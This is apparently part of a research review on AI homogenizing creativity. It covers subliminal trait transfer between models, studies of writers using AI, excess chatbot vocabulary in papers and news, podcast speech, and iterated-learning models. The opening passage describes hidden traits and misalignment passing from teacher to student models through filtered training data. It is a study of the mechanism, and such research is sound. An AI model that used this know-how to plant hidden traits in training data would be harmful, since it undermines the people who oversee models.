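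The fondness can also affect related tastes. Zhao and Zhong (2026), in *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, tested 30 colors, 30 animals and 30 cities in several models. A teacher that loved emerald could raise its student's probability of answering "green" more than that of answering "emerald". The teacher's favorite gained most in only 24.7% of cases, though that is well above the roughly 3% expected if the ranking of 30 options were random. Gains were larger among similar options, so these tastes are related to some extent. Zhao and Zhong did not test whether a student that liked green also became more honest or more agreeable.

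Other evidence suggests that the student learns something narrower than a taste. Tan and colleagues found that prompts mentioning owls, even one about hating them, prevented the fondness for owls, but a prompt about loving birds did not. They suspect the student mainly learns to give more weight to the word "owl".

The effect is also fragile. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found that it appears when researchers train a small set of added weights, a method called LoRA, but disappears when they retrain the whole model. It depends on the system prompt too. In one setup, a Qwen student named the wolf in 50.4% of its answers when given the system prompt from its training, but in 12.9% when the prompt was empty.

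A model that no longer shows a default in its answers may still have the disposition behind it. Vo and colleagues passed a love of owls through ten generations of Qwen models, each trained on numbers from the one before. The share of answers that mentioned owls fell from 55.6% in the first generation of students to 21.1% in the tenth. Without the usual system prompt, the tenth generation never mentioned owls, but its activations were still shifted in the owl direction for every question. The rate of decline may not be typical, because two of the three chains started from teachers that the team had chosen because many of their number lists passed the filter.

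### From an imposed taste to a natural default

In all of these experiments, researchers gave a model a taste or a persona and then looked for other changes. This can show that changing a model's taste may change its character, but not that a taste the model already had reveals its character, because the same taste can have other causes. The inoculated models, for example, had unpopular tastes without the malice.

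Common defaults also differ from the tastes that caused misalignment. Rivers, glossy pictures and contemplative essays are conventional, so they are more like the popular tastes Woodruff used as a control than like recorder solos. Training on those popular tastes caused little or no misalignment, but Woodruff did not test for milder changes, such as whether the model became more agreeable or more cautious.

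To test whether taste and character change together, researchers could start with a default that nobody trained on purpose, such as quiet endings in stories, and predict which trait should go with it, perhaps backing down when a user disagrees. They could then train many versions of one model on different mixtures of ordinary data and check whether the versions with more quiet endings also back down more. Detecting a correlation of 0.3 by the usual statistical standards would take about 85 versions. Comparing existing chatbots would require no further training, but there are few independent ones, and they differ in too many other ways.

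A correlation could come from a shared cause in the data, so the researchers would also need to change each trait separately. They could fine-tune some versions of a model on stories with varied endings and others on equally good stories that all end quietly, then compare how often each group backs down in arguments. They could also train a model to hold its ground in arguments, then count how many of its stories end quietly. If changing either trait changed the other, the quiet endings would be part of a character. If the traits were correlated but changing one didn't affect the other, an observer could still use the endings to predict how a model argues, but only for models trained on similar data.

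## Experiments with people who create with AI help

A model's tendency to write quiet endings can change what people write only if they keep those endings. Researchers ask some people to do a creative task with an AI tool and others to do it alone, then compare how varied each group's work is. In most of these experiments, people who use AI produce slightly more similar work, though the result depends a lot on how they use it.

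*Does generative AI make us think alike?* (de Rooij and Biskjaer, 2026) is a meta-analysis that pooled 61 results from 19 studies. A conference version, *Generative AI Makes Creative Output More Homogeneous* (2026), reports a pooled effect of d = 0.334, meaning that people's work was about a third of a standard deviation more similar with AI. If similarity scores follow a bell curve, a random score from the AI group would be higher than one from the unassisted group about 59% of the time, compared with 50% if AI made no difference.

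Journals are less likely to publish studies that find no effect, which can inflate a pooled estimate. De Rooij and Biskjaer checked for this and concluded that it did not explain their result, although such checks can miss a moderate bias with only 19 studies. The effect also remained when they varied the analysis.

The size of the effect depends on the task. Dolan (2026) reports in *Real-world evidence shows generative AI is making human creative output more uniform* that it was strongest when people generated ideas for a defined problem, such as how to improve public transportation. It was weaker in writing, visual art and open-ended exercises such as listing uses for a paperclip, with no clear difference among these three. Perhaps a defined problem has fewer obvious solutions, so a model suggests the same ones to everybody. But the studies also used different models and interfaces, which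 could explain part of the difference between tasks.

### How every story can improve while the set narrows

Doshi and Hauser (2024) ran the first well-known experiment of this kind, reported in *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*. In it, 293 people wrote an eight-sentence story for young readers about an adventure on the open seas, in a jungle or on another planet. One group wrote alone, another could request a three-sentence story idea from GPT-4, and a third could request up to five ideas. Writers could not change the prompt, which asked only for a story summary on the topic, so the ideas they received were close to GPT-4's unprompted defaults.

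Another 600 people rated the stories before learning which writers had been offered help. Access to one idea raised the average novelty score by 5.4%, and access to five raised it by 8.1%. Scores for usefulness, which included how likely a publisher would be to develop the story, rose by 3.7% and 9.0%. Writers who had done poorly on an earlier creativity test gained the most, while those who had done best gained almost nothing.

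To measure similarity, Doshi and Hauser turned each story into an embedding and compared it with the average embedding of all the other stories in its group:

similarity = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|).

Here a is the story's list of numbers and b is the average of the other lists. To get a · b, we multiply the matching numbers and add the results. The length of a list, such as |a|, is the square root of the sum of its squared numbers.

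Suppose an embedding had only four numbers, which showed whether a story contained a mutiny, a whale, a stowaway and a hidden map. Three people writing alone each include a different one of the first three. An AI tool then suggests a hidden map to all of them, and they all add it. The ratings in the table are invented.

| Writer | Story written alone | Rating | Story with the AI idea | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
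| Ana | (1, 0, 0, 0) | 5 | (1, 0, 0, 1) | 6 |
| Ben | (0, 1, 0, 0) | 4 | (0, 1, 0, 1) | 6 |
| Chloe | (0, 0, 1, 0) | 6 | (0, 0, 1, 1) | 7 |

Without AI, the average of Ben's and Chloe's stories is (0, 0.5, 0.5, 0). It shares nothing with Ana's story, so her similarity score is 0. With the map, their average is (0, 0.5, 0.5, 1) and Ana's score is 1/(√2 × √1.5), or about 0.58. Ben's and Chloe's scores rise by the same amount. Each story gets a better rating because the map adds a twist, but someone who reads all three will find the same twist in each.

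The change in the real experiment was much smaller. On a scale from 0 to 100, similarity rose by 0.87 points for writers with access to one idea and by 0.72 points for those with access to five. Scores for the unassisted stories spanned only 8.1 points, so these increases are about a tenth of that range.

Writers with access to AI also stayed fairly close to the ideas they received. Their stories were about four points more similar to those ideas than unassisted stories were to a random AI idea on the same topic. This would not have made the stories more alike if GPT-4 had given each writer a very different idea. The loss of variety therefore seems to require both a model that offers similar ideas and people who follow them.

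Doshi and Hauser compare the result to a social dilemma, because each writer benefits from using AI but readers end up with less variety overall. *The Hidden Cost of AI-Assisted Creativity*, which they co-wrote for MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, reports the same pattern in later experiments with caption contests and collaborative storytelling.

### Indian and American writers

When people's work becomes more alike, some may change more than others. Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024), in *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, studied this with 60 Indian and 58 American participants. Everyone wrote four short texts in English: three about their favorite food, public figure and festival, and one asking their boss for two weeks off. As about half of them typed, GPT-4o suggested up to ten words at a time, which they could accept with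 the Tab key. For the Indian participants, its first suggestion was always pizza or sushi for the food and Christmas for the festival.

The average similarity between Indian and American texts rose from 0.48 without AI to 0.54 with it. The team also compared texts when only one of the two groups had used AI, to find out which group's writing had moved towards the other's.

| Texts compared | Increase in similarity with AI (d) |
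|---|---|
| Indians with other Indians | 0.26 |
| Americans with other Americans | 0.33 |
| Indians with Americans, both using AI | 0.44 |
| Indians using AI with Americans writing alone | 0.22 |
| Americans using AI with Indians writing alone | 0.12 |

The last two rows suggest that AI moved Indian writing towards American writing more than the reverse. Both effects are small, and the difference between them may be partly due to how much each group used the tool. AI suggestions supplied about 53% of the Indian participants' text and 42% of the Americans'. The statistical tests also overstate the certainty of the evidence, because the main comparison between countries treated 6,960 pairs of texts as independent observations, although they came from only 118 people.

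AI also made the two groups' writing harder to tell apart. A classifier predicted writers' countries correctly 90.6% of the time when they wrote without AI and 83.5% when they wrote with it. For the emails alone, its accuracy fell from 82.9% to 60%, barely better than the 55% from always guessing "Indian". Emails to a boss rarely mention national dishes or festivals, so Agarwal and colleagues conclude that AI changed the writers' style as well as their subjects. But GPT-4o's most common suggestions for the emails included stock phrases such as "finds you well". Both groups may have converged on standard office English, rather than Indians adopting an American style.

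The effect on what people wrote about was less clear. None of the 24 Indians writing alone chose sushi as their favorite food, compared with three of the 36 who had AI suggestions. The share who wrote about Christmas was almost the same, at three of 24 and five of 36.

The descriptions seem to have changed more. One participant writing alone about Diwali, a Hindu festival, described worshipping the goddess Laxmi, while another who used AI wrote about "family gatherings and joyous celebrations". Someone writing alone about biryani, a rice dish, explained the Malabar style and its use of nutmeg, while someone with AI praised the dish's "rich flavors". These examples show how a person can reject the model's suggested subject but still accept its generic description of their own. The team picked them as illustrations, so they don't show how common the change was.

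### After people stop using the tool

If people absorb a model's habits, their work might remain more alike even after they stop using it. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *When ChatGPT is gone*, tested this with 61 university students who did creative tasks every day for a week. About half used ChatGPT on days 2 to 6. Everyone worked without it on days 1 and 7 and again about a month later. The table shows how similar the students' answers were when they listed unusual uses for an object.

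| Day | Students who never used ChatGPT | Students who used it on days 2 to 6 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.36 | 0.35 |
| 2 to 6, average | 0.37 | 0.51 |
| 7 | 0.33 | 0.36 |
| 30 | 0.33 | 0.39 |

ChatGPT improved the students' ideas while they had it, but most of the improvement disappeared once they worked alone. The gap in similarity between the groups also shrank, from an average of 0.13 while one group used ChatGPT to 0.03 on day 7 and 0.06 on day 30.

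The gap was larger after a month than after a day, which is odd because an effect of the earlier sessions should fade with time. The tests used different objects, and with about 30 students in each group, a few similar answers could make a difference of this size. Some students may also have kept using ChatGPT in the three weeks between the tests. Another measure of variety, based on a two-dimensional map of the answers, showed no difference between the groups on day 7 but less variety among the ChatGPT users on day 30.

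*Human Creativity in the Age of LLMs* (Kumar, Jordan and colleagues, 2024), a larger study with 1,100 participants across two experiments, found a lasting effect from one kind of help but not from another. In one experiment, people thought of uses for three objects, such as a tire or a shoe. GPT-4o gave some of them a list of seven uses for each object and others seven strategies based on SCAMPER, a standard brainstorming technique, while the rest had no help. Everyone then played the video game Snake for a minute and thought of uses for a new object without help.

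Neither kind of help made people more original or productive on the last object. Those who had received strategies also produced a less varied set of ideas than the other two groups. This makes sense, because a list of uses for a tire is little help with a shoe, while a brainstorming strategy applies to both. But a worksheet or a human teacher might have had the same effect by giving everybody the same strategies. The test came only a minute or so after the practice rounds, so it can't show whether the effect lasts for days.

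De Rooij and Biskjaer also found signs of persistence across several studies, but they consider this preliminary because few studies have tested it. They compare it to fixation, a psychological effect in which seeing examples limits the ideas people have afterwards.

### Who has the idea and who writes the text

Some ways of using AI reduce variety much less than others. Dong and Yakura (2026), in *Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate*, had native and non-native English speakers write and explain metaphors. One group worked without AI. In a second group, AI suggested both the metaphor and the explanation. In a third, people thought of their own metaphor and AI only helped them explain it. The table shows how similar each metaphor was to the average of the others on the same topic, so lower numbers mean more variety.

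| Writers | No AI | AI suggests the metaphor | AI only helps with the explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Native speakers | 0.421 | 0.457 | 0.426 |
| Non-native speakers | 0.398 | 0.451 | 0.409 |

The metaphors were clearly more alike when AI suggested them, but not when people thought of their own and AI helped with the wording. When Dong and Yakura included the explanations in the comparison, both groups with AI produced less varied writing than the group without it. Help with wording therefore left the ideas varied but made people express them in more similar ways.

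Without AI, the non-native speakers' metaphors were more varied than the native speakers'. The difference was 0.024 without AI suggestions and 0.006 with them, though this reduction could be due to chance. Non-native speakers could also use AI in their own language and have it translate the result. Those who did produced the most varied metaphors of anyone using AI, but they chose this option themselves, so they may have differed from the others in other ways.

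*Dynamics of Collective Diversity in Human-AI Co-Creation for Creative Tasks* (Nguyen, Tschiatschek and colleagues, 2026) compared more ways of dividing the work. Participants wrote very short stories from three given words, or suggested explanations for strange events, such as stars vanishing from the sky one by one. Variety was lowest when the researchers used a model's answers unchanged, as if people had copied them. For the vanishing stars, three sample answers from the model all involved dark matter, while three from people involved an artist, a cloud and aliens. Variety was higher when people edited the model's draft or the model finished theirs, but still lower than when people worked alone.

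The best results with a single model came when it suggested ideas and people wrote the text. Their explanations were then more varied than those of people working alone, and their stories only slightly less varied. This seems to conflict with Dong and Yakura's finding that AI suggestions narrow the range of ideas. One reason may be that a suggested metaphor is nearly a finished answer, while the participants in Nguyen's experiment had to turn an idea into their own text. Nguyen's team also measured the whole text, so people's own wording added to the variety.

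Nguyen and colleagues then replaced the single model with a random mix of five models from different developers and gave them various personas. This increased variety in most of the arrangements they tested. Because they changed the models and the personas together, we can't tell which mattered more. Wenger and Kenett found that switching between developers added almost no variety to lists of uses for an object, so the personas may explain much of the increase. But when Dong and Yakura had models write metaphors in the roles of their actual participants, the results were less varied than those of every human group, including people who used AI suggestions.

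A model can also help without suggesting anything. In *Partnering with Generative AI* (2025), people developed their ideas with a model that asked them questions, and their revised ideas were more varied than their original ones. *Diverse AI Personas Can Mitigate the Homogenization Effect in Human-AI Collaborative Ideation* (2025) argues that AI help does not have to reduce variety, and that the loss in earlier experiments may come from how people used AI. The experiments with questions and mixed models support this. But users would have to choose these methods. Dong and Yakura found that AI suggestions improved the ratings of people's metaphors, so a writer who wants a good rating has a reason to choose suggestions, even though they reduce variety most.

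### From a single task to a culture

Most experiments compare a group in which everyone can use AI with a group in which nobody can. In a real population, only some people use it. Nguyen and colleagues measure variety as the average difference between two random works. If a share x of people use AI, this is

variety = (1 − x)² × D_alone + x² × D_AI + 2x(1 − x) × D_between.

D_alone is the average difference between two works made without AI, D_AI is the average difference between two works made with AI, and D_between is the average difference between a work made with AI and one made without it. Suppose these are 0.6, 0.4 and 0.7.

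| Share of people using AI | Variety |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.600 |
| 25% | 0.625 |
| 50% | 0.600 |
| 75% | 0.525 |
| 100% | 0.400 |

In this example, variety rises at first because the AI-assisted works are unlike anything people make alone. It peaks when a quarter of people use AI and drops below its starting level once more than half do. Nguyen and colleagues found a similar peak in several of the arrangements that used a mixture of models. However, they simulated each level of use by combining works from different groups, rather than letting participants choose whether to use AI.

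De Rooij and Biskjaer argue that a small effect could become important because so many people use similar systems. In the formula, the effect depends only on the share of people who use AI, so a larger population does not increase it by itself. The loss could exceed what experiments find when everyone uses AI only if something else added to it, such as people imitating AI-assisted work they have read.

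Participants in short experiments usually work alone for a few minutes and never see what the others have made. People outside the laboratory read the same books, copy one another and follow fashions, so their work without AI may be less varied than work made without it in an experiment. People outside the laboratory also choose their own subjects. Two novelists who use the same model for a war story and a comedy will probably produce less similar work than two participants with the same assignment.

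The participants are rarely professionals, either. Doshi and Hauser did not select people for their writing skill, and a novelist whose reputation depends on originality might reject more of GPT-4's ideas. People also contribute much less to some creative work than they do in these experiments. *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?* (2026) points out that most research treats AI as a person's assistant. We can learn little from that research about a process that AI mostly runs, with a person contributing at only one stage.

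Experiments also count every story equally, whereas publishers and readers choose among them. An editor might favor AI-assisted stories because each one seems better on its own, which would reduce variety further. But an editor who has just read several similar stories might prefer a different one.

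## Changes in published writing and speech since 2022

Collections of published text include work people wrote alone, work they edited with a chatbot and work a chatbot produced almost entirely. Researchers compare texts from before and after November 30, 2022, when ChatGPT came out.

A word that chatbots favor may have become more common since 2022 because it was already gaining popularity, because models wrote or edited some of the texts, or because people picked it up and now use it themselves. If people stopped using these tools, the machine writing would end, but people could keep using the word.

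### How to estimate the excess of a word

*Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary* (Kobak, González-Márquez and colleagues, 2025) adapts a method used to estimate excess deaths during the Covid-19 pandemic. It uses 15.1 million biomedical abstracts from 2010 to 2024 to compare how often each word appeared in 2024 with what its earlier trend would predict.

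Let p₂₀₂₁ and p₂₀₂₂ be the shares of abstracts that contained a word in those years. According to the preprint, *Delving into ChatGPT usage in academic writing through excess vocabulary* (2024), the expected share in 2024 is

q = p₂₀₂₂ + 2 × max(p₂₀₂₂ − p₂₀₂₁, 0).

The expected share extends the rise from 2021 to 2022 for two more years. If the word was becoming less common, the expected share stays at its 2022 level, which keeps the estimated excess low. The team left out 2023 because ChatGPT could already have affected that year's writing.

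Suppose a word appeared in 4.0% of abstracts in 2021, 4.2% in 2022 and 9.8% in 2024. Extending the 2021–2022 trend gives an expected share of 4.2 + 2 × 0.2 = 4.6% in 2024. The excess is 9.8 − 4.6 = 5.2 percentage points, and the word is about 2.1 times as common as expected. With 1.5 million abstracts a year, that is 78,000 more abstracts containing the word than expected.

The three shares are invented, but 5.2 points is the excess that Kobak and colleagues found for "potential". "Delves" is much rarer, so its excess was smaller in points, but the word was 28 times as common as expected. In earlier years, most excess words were nouns for new subjects, such as "ebola" in 2015. In 2024 there were 379 excess words of style, and two thirds of them were verbs. New research topics can't easily explain a sudden rise in "underscores" and "showcasing".

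The team then counted abstracts that contained at least one word from a set. Ten common words, including "crucial", "insights" and "notably", had an excess of 13.4 percentage points, and a separate set of 291 rarer words had an excess of 13.6. Four words related to Covid-19 had an excess of 6.9 points in 2021. Kobak and colleagues conclude that at least 13.5% of the 2024 abstracts were processed with a language model. The true share could be higher, because a model can write an abstract without any of these words.

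However, 13.5% is a minimum only if scientists have barely increased their use of words like "crucial" when writing without help, because any such increase would account for part of the excess. Kobak and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't separate this adoption from machine writing, though they expect adoption to be much smaller and slower. The pattern across countries fits machine writing. The excess was about 5 points for Britain and Australia and about 20 for China, South Korea and Taiwan, where more authors have reason to want help with English. But native speakers may use models just as often and be better at deleting the conspicuous words.

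An excess of one word doesn't show homogenization either. As a word spreads, two texts become more likely to differ in whether they contain it, until half of all texts contain it. With the invented shares, the chance that exactly one of two random abstracts contains the word rises from 8.8% to 17.7%. Researchers have to measure variety directly to find out whether writing has become less varied.

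### News in 34 languages

Juzek (2026), in *AI-Associated Lexical Shifts Across 34 Languages*, looked for similar changes in news. For each language, GPT-4.1-mini received the first halves of up to 100,000 sentences from 2020 and 2021 and wrote the rest. Juzek compared these endings with the real ones to find the words the model overuses. In English, "emphasize" appeared within the first dozen words of 5,180 of the model's endings and 16 of the human ones. Verbs with a similar meaning were among the model's overused words in 24 of the 34 languages.

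Between 2020–2021 and 2023–2024, the 20 words that the model most overused in each language became more common in published news in 26 languages and less common in eight. Their use rose by an average of 15.1%, with increases of 25.5% in English and 70.8% in German and a decrease of 33.2% in Persian. Words that people and the model used about equally often became 4.5% less common.

The changes were statistically significant in every language, including those that showed a fall. Almost any difference is significant in a sample of billions of words, so the size and direction of the changes matter more. The collection draws on a different mix of news sites each year and doesn't record which site each sentence came from. Some of the rises and falls may therefore reflect changes in the mix of sites.

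Another problem is that the starting period fell during the pandemic. A word that was unusually rare in those years would look as if the model overused it, and would later recover without AI. "Captivated", which is on the English list, might be an example, since there were fewer concerts and exhibitions to review. Juzek's longer series, which covers ten languages from 2012, partly addresses this problem. Words for emphasis, importance and care were fairly stable until 2021, with slight rises in some cases, and increased much faster after 2022. Models may have sped up the change in words that were already rising.

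Even so, readers can't tell from a newspaper's text whether a reporter pasted in the word or thought of it. Juzek considers repeated exposure a plausible route to adoption, but treats the evidence as correlational and does not conclude that languages are becoming more alike.

### Whether writing became less varied

Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues (2025) measured variety directly in *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity*, using more than 880,000 texts from seven datasets. *Nature Human Behaviour* published the work in August 2026. The first of its three studies has two parts, a time series of published writing and a separate experiment in which models rewrote older texts.

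The time series covers 318,490 stories from Reddit, 379,583 articles from the local news site Patch and 80,238 abstracts of computer science preprints. It runs from 2018 to November 2024, or a year earlier for Patch. The team scored every text on five measures of complexity, such as the ratio of distinct words to total words and the average distance between grammatically linked words. For each month, they calculated the variance of each measure across that month's texts and averaged the five results.

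They then fitted a trend that could jump when ChatGPT appeared and take a new slope afterwards.

| Texts | Trend before ChatGPT | Jump at its release | Change in slope afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preprint abstracts | Falling | None detected | Downward |
| Patch articles | Rising slightly | Sharp drop | Downward, but barely significant |
| Reddit stories | No clear trend | None detected | Downward |

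The gradual decline in variety has better support than a sharp drop at the release, because the decline appears in all three collections and the drop appears only in Patch. Sourati and colleagues describe a sharp drop, as does the press summary, Scimex's *Chatbots are making our writing more similar* (2026). A change in Patch's contributors could also be responsible for the drop there, since few local reporters are likely to have changed how they wrote within weeks. Among the preprints, variety was already falling before the release, and it fell nearly three times as fast afterward.

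The team used a detector called Binoculars to estimate the monthly share of AI-written texts. To see whether AI use was linked to the decline, they tested whether earlier AI use helped predict variety beyond what earlier variety already predicted. It did for preprints, with a lag of up to five months, and for Reddit, with a lag of up to 20 months, but not for Patch. The Reddit result is fragile because the test estimated about 40 coefficients from about 60 months of usable data. Even where AI use predicted variety, a third factor could have affected both.

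The monthly figures include all texts, so they combine machine writing with people's adoption of the models' style. Recalculating them with only the texts that the detector classified as human would help separate the two. If variety still fell, either people were adopting the style or the detector was missing texts that models had lightly edited.

### What a model's edits remove

The rewriting experiment tests machine writing alone. Sourati and colleagues asked three models to revise 1,000 Reddit stories and 1,000 preprint abstracts written before ChatGPT was released. The table shows how the variance in the texts' complexity changed with two of the requests.

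| Model | Request | Preprint abstracts | Reddit stories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Pro | Rephrase | −21% | −16% |
| Gemini Pro | Improve syntax and grammar | −18% | −24% |
| GPT-3.5 | Rephrase | −22% | −31% |
| GPT-3.5 | Improve syntax and grammar | −21% | −25% |
| Llama 3 70B | Rephrase | −29% | −50% |
| Llama 3 70B | Improve syntax and grammar | +23% | −24% |

The paper's abstract reports a 21% to 50% reduction in variety, but these results range more widely, and in one case variety rose. The revisions usually changed the meaning little, and in 87% of cases the embeddings of the original and the revision had a similarity above 0.95.

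Only some published texts go through a model. If a fifth of them did, and the model cut their variance by 30%, the overall variance would fall by 6%. The fall would be smaller if the revisions also made those texts differ on average from the rest. Machine writing could therefore cause a gradual decline like the one in the time series, though it would probably be small at first.

In the second study, the team tested whether edits hide the writer's traits. They used speeches from the US Congress, student essays, reactions to news articles and Facebook posts, all by people whose traits were known from records or questionnaires. They trained classifiers to predict these traits from the original texts, then tested them on the rewritten ones. The scores below combine two kinds of error, and a perfect score is 1.

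| Trait | Original | Rewritten | Guessing | Advantage over guessing lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 0.694 | 0.623 | 0.495 | 36% |
| Personality | 0.658 | 0.602 | 0.514 | 39% |
| Political party | 0.664 | 0.591 | 0.490 | 42% |
| Empathy | 0.657 | 0.603 | 0.541 | 47% |
| Moral values | 0.640 | 0.578 | 0.521 | 52% |
| Age group | 0.351 | 0.260 | 0.244 | 85% |

Most scores fell by only five to nine points, but the classifiers had not been much better than guessing before the rewriting. Afterward, they more often misclassified writers as older, male or Democratic. Because the classifiers were trained only on original texts, some of the added errors may have come from the unfamiliar style. Training new classifiers on revised texts would show whether the clues about the writers had disappeared or only changed form.

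The third study measured how rewriting affected individual clues. In the original congressional speeches, men used fewer negative-emotion words than women, and rewriting removed most of this difference. Some of the other losses are less convincing. The study counts the correlation between extraversion and pronouns as lost because it was no longer statistically significant, but it fell only from 0.064 to 0.055. The stronger correlation between neuroticism and negative-emotion words remained, at 0.190 before rewriting and 0.199 after.

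### Older trends and changes in who publishes

Scientific papers also became more similar in content and style after ChatGPT's release in 2022, and the number of papers per author rose, according to a study of more than 400,000 articles in the Web of Science database. *AI是否正让文化和认知走向同质化* (Liu Xia, 2026), an article in the Chinese newspaper *Science and Technology Daily*, summarizes the study from a *Nature* feature of September 1.

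The rise in output makes the rise in similarity harder to interpret. If a fifth of authors use AI and publish twice as much as before, while everyone else publishes at the same rate, the share of papers by AI users grows from 20% to 33%. If those authors work in fields where writing is more standardized, papers will become more alike on average even if nobody's style has changed.

*Divergent LLM Adoption and Heterogeneous Convergence Paths in Research Writing* (2025) compares researchers who used GPT with those who didn't. After ChatGPT appeared, the users' writing moved markedly towards GPT's style, while the non-users' writing was more stable. This favors machine writing as the explanation over people picking up GPT's phrases, because non-users should have picked them up too. The evidence depends on identifying the users correctly, which is hard to do from text alone because someone who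 has only picked up a model's phrases can look like a user.

Scientific writing was changing long before chatbots. *Shifting norms in scholarly publications* (2025) covers 17 million papers since 2000 and reports growing numbers of authors, longer abstracts and more hyperbole, especially after 2023. A researcher who compared only 2020 with 2024 could mistake part of this older trend for an effect of AI. Kobak and colleagues' method allows for a steady rise, but it estimates that rise from just two years of data.

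*How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026) shows that a simple before-and-after comparison can mislead. It examines 44 years of papers from CHI, a conference on how people use computers, and measures the share of four-word phrases that appear in at least two papers. The share averaged 0.39% from 2009 to 2020, rose to between 0.42% and 0.45% from 2021 to 2025, and returned to 0.39% in 2026. The rise began before any author could have used ChatGPT, and it disappeared in the year when AI use should have been most common. An earlier version of the comparison also counted phrases from a publisher's copyright notice, which appeared in 20 of the 25 papers (80%) sampled from 2020 but 6% of those from 2019.

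Findings about variety can also depend on what researchers measure. In *The Creative Link Between Words and Ideas is Weakening*, Moon, Kushlev and colleagues compared personal statements by 372,793 college applicants from before and after ChatGPT's release. The words became more varied, but the ideas became less so, both within essays and between them. Applicants, like scientists, can paste in a model's text, so this result also can't distinguish machine-written text from people adopting models' habits in their own writing.

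### AI-favored words in unscripted speech

Speech is a better test of adoption than writing because people can't paste a chatbot's sentence into a live conversation. If they say "delve" without a script, the word came from their own vocabulary. *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication* (Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues, 2024) therefore uses podcasts. Its latest version covers 824,634 episodes from January 2017 to April 2026. Each episode has at least two speakers who take turns, and was classified as spontaneous by an audio model trained on human ratings of features such as hesitations and repeated words.

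To find the words that ChatGPT favors, Yakura's team had GPT models edit texts from before its release and compared the results with the originals. They then estimated how often people would have said each favored word if ChatGPT had never appeared. Kobak and colleagues made their estimates by extending a trend line. Yakura's team instead combined other words that the models neither favored nor avoided, weighting them so that the combination tracked the favored word's frequency before the release. The estimated effect is the difference between the favored word's frequency and that of the combination after the release.

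In science and technology podcasts, the share of episodes with "delve" was about 44% above this estimate 13 to 18 months after the release, with a 95% confidence interval of 22% to 63%. The share was about 30% above the estimate in education and business podcasts, 9% above in a general sample and 7% below in sports. Of the 36 words that the models favored most, 28 became more common, though the evidence was clear for only 13. The team also tried 28 earlier dates in place of the real release date and found no comparable change.

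Yakura and colleagues also tested whether talking to a chatbot could cause such a change. They had 496 people play a picture-guessing game with a chatbot that used one of two synonyms, such as "mug" or "cup". After three minutes of unrelated tasks, the participants described new pictures aloud. They used the chatbot's word 58% of the time and the alternative 23% of the time. Only 15 people had noticed a pattern in the chatbot's vocabulary. The test came minutes after the game, so it can't show how long the habit lasts.

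Together, the podcasts and the experiment are good evidence of adoption, although some speakers may have prepared with notes from a chatbot. Speakers may also have learned the words from AI-written articles or from other people, which would still be adoption, though less direct. The podcasts are all in English, and their speakers are not typical. The effect is also narrow, since only a few dozen words became more common, and we can infer little from that about whether people's conversations have become less varied in subject or opinion.

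### Words that people now avoid

In the podcasts, the use of "delve" peaked around the middle of 2024 and then fell. Over the last six months recorded, it was 15% below the estimate in science and technology, 30% below in business and 35% below in the general sample.

Newer GPT models also use "delve" less, so people may be hearing and reading it less often. But that alone should only bring people's own use of the word back to its old level. A fall below that level suggests that some speakers avoid it because it now sounds like AI, as Yakura and colleagues propose. Less notorious words, including "boast", "meticulous" and "showcase", have stayed more common than before.

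Liu Xia describes avoiding words associated with chatbots as an instinctive defense of human distinctiveness, but this is also a way chatbots influence speech. Someone who has always said "delve" and now avoids it has changed her speech because of chatbots, even if she has never used one. If many people drop the same words, variety in language can fall further.

Avoidance also makes machine writing harder to measure. An author can let a model write an abstract and then delete "delve" and "crucial", so a fall in the use of such words doesn't show that people use AI less. When CHI's shared phrases returned to their old level in 2026, authors may have been relying less on chatbots, or they may have become better at removing telltale phrases.

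## Models and simulations of how a shared default spreads through a culture

ChatGPT has been public for only four years, too short a time to show whether a fall in variety will continue, level off or reverse. To look further ahead, researchers use methods from cultural evolution, the study of how culture, meaning anything people learn from one another, changes as they pass it on.

Culture changes when people come up with something new (variation), when they copy some things more than others (selection), and when they alter what they copy (distortion in transmission). In *Machine culture*, Brinkmann, Baumann and colleagues (2023) argue that intelligent machines will affect variation, selection and transmission. A chatbot's defaults matter most for transmission, because the model changes the text that passes through it in a similar direction each time.

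### How repeated learning brings out a shared bias

Griffiths and Kalish (2007), in *Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents*, worked out what happens when people learn a language from someone who learned it in the same way. Each learner hears some sentences, infers which language the speaker uses, and then produces sentences for the next learner. Before hearing anything, the learner considers some languages more likely than others. These starting probabilities are the prior, and the learner updates them with Bayes' rule. The prior covers anything that makes a language easier to adopt, including the limits of memory, so it doesn't have to be innate.

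Griffiths and Kalish proved that if each learner chooses a language at random according to their updated probabilities, the chance that a learner speaks a given language approaches its prior probability as the chain gets longer, whatever the first person spoke. This happens because the prior influences every learner in the chain, while the first speaker's sentences are only one piece of evidence.

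Suppose people describe time as either a river or a glacier, and each learner hears one metaphor from the previous learner. Speakers use their usual metaphor 90% of the time, and every learner starts with a prior of 80% for the river.

| Learner | Chance of adopting the river if the first speaker preferred the glacier | Chance if the first speaker preferred the river |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 37% | 91% |
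| 2nd | 57% | 86% |
| 3rd | 68% | 83% |
| 5th | 77% | 81% |
| 10th | 80% | 80% |

After ten learners, the starting point makes almost no difference. The long-run share comes from how often learners switch:

share of river = switches to river / (switches to river + switches away).

Here a glacier speaker's pupil adopts the river 37.4% of the time and a river speaker's pupil adopts the glacier 9.4% of the time, so the long-run share of river speakers is 37.4/(37.4 + 9.4), or about 80%.

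At any given time, one chain in five still uses the glacier metaphor, so this kind of copying narrows a culture only as far as the learners' shared bias. The outcome can be more extreme when learners always adopt whichever metaphor seems likelier, much as a language model does at a very low temperature. If speakers strayed from their usual metaphor 25% of the time instead of 10%, a learner who heard "glacier" would still consider the river more likely, so every learner would adopt the river. At 10%, learners would adopt whichever metaphor they heard, and the two would become equally common. Griffiths and Kalish likewise found that when learners pick the likeliest option, the result depends on how much they hear and how accurate it is, as well as on the prior.

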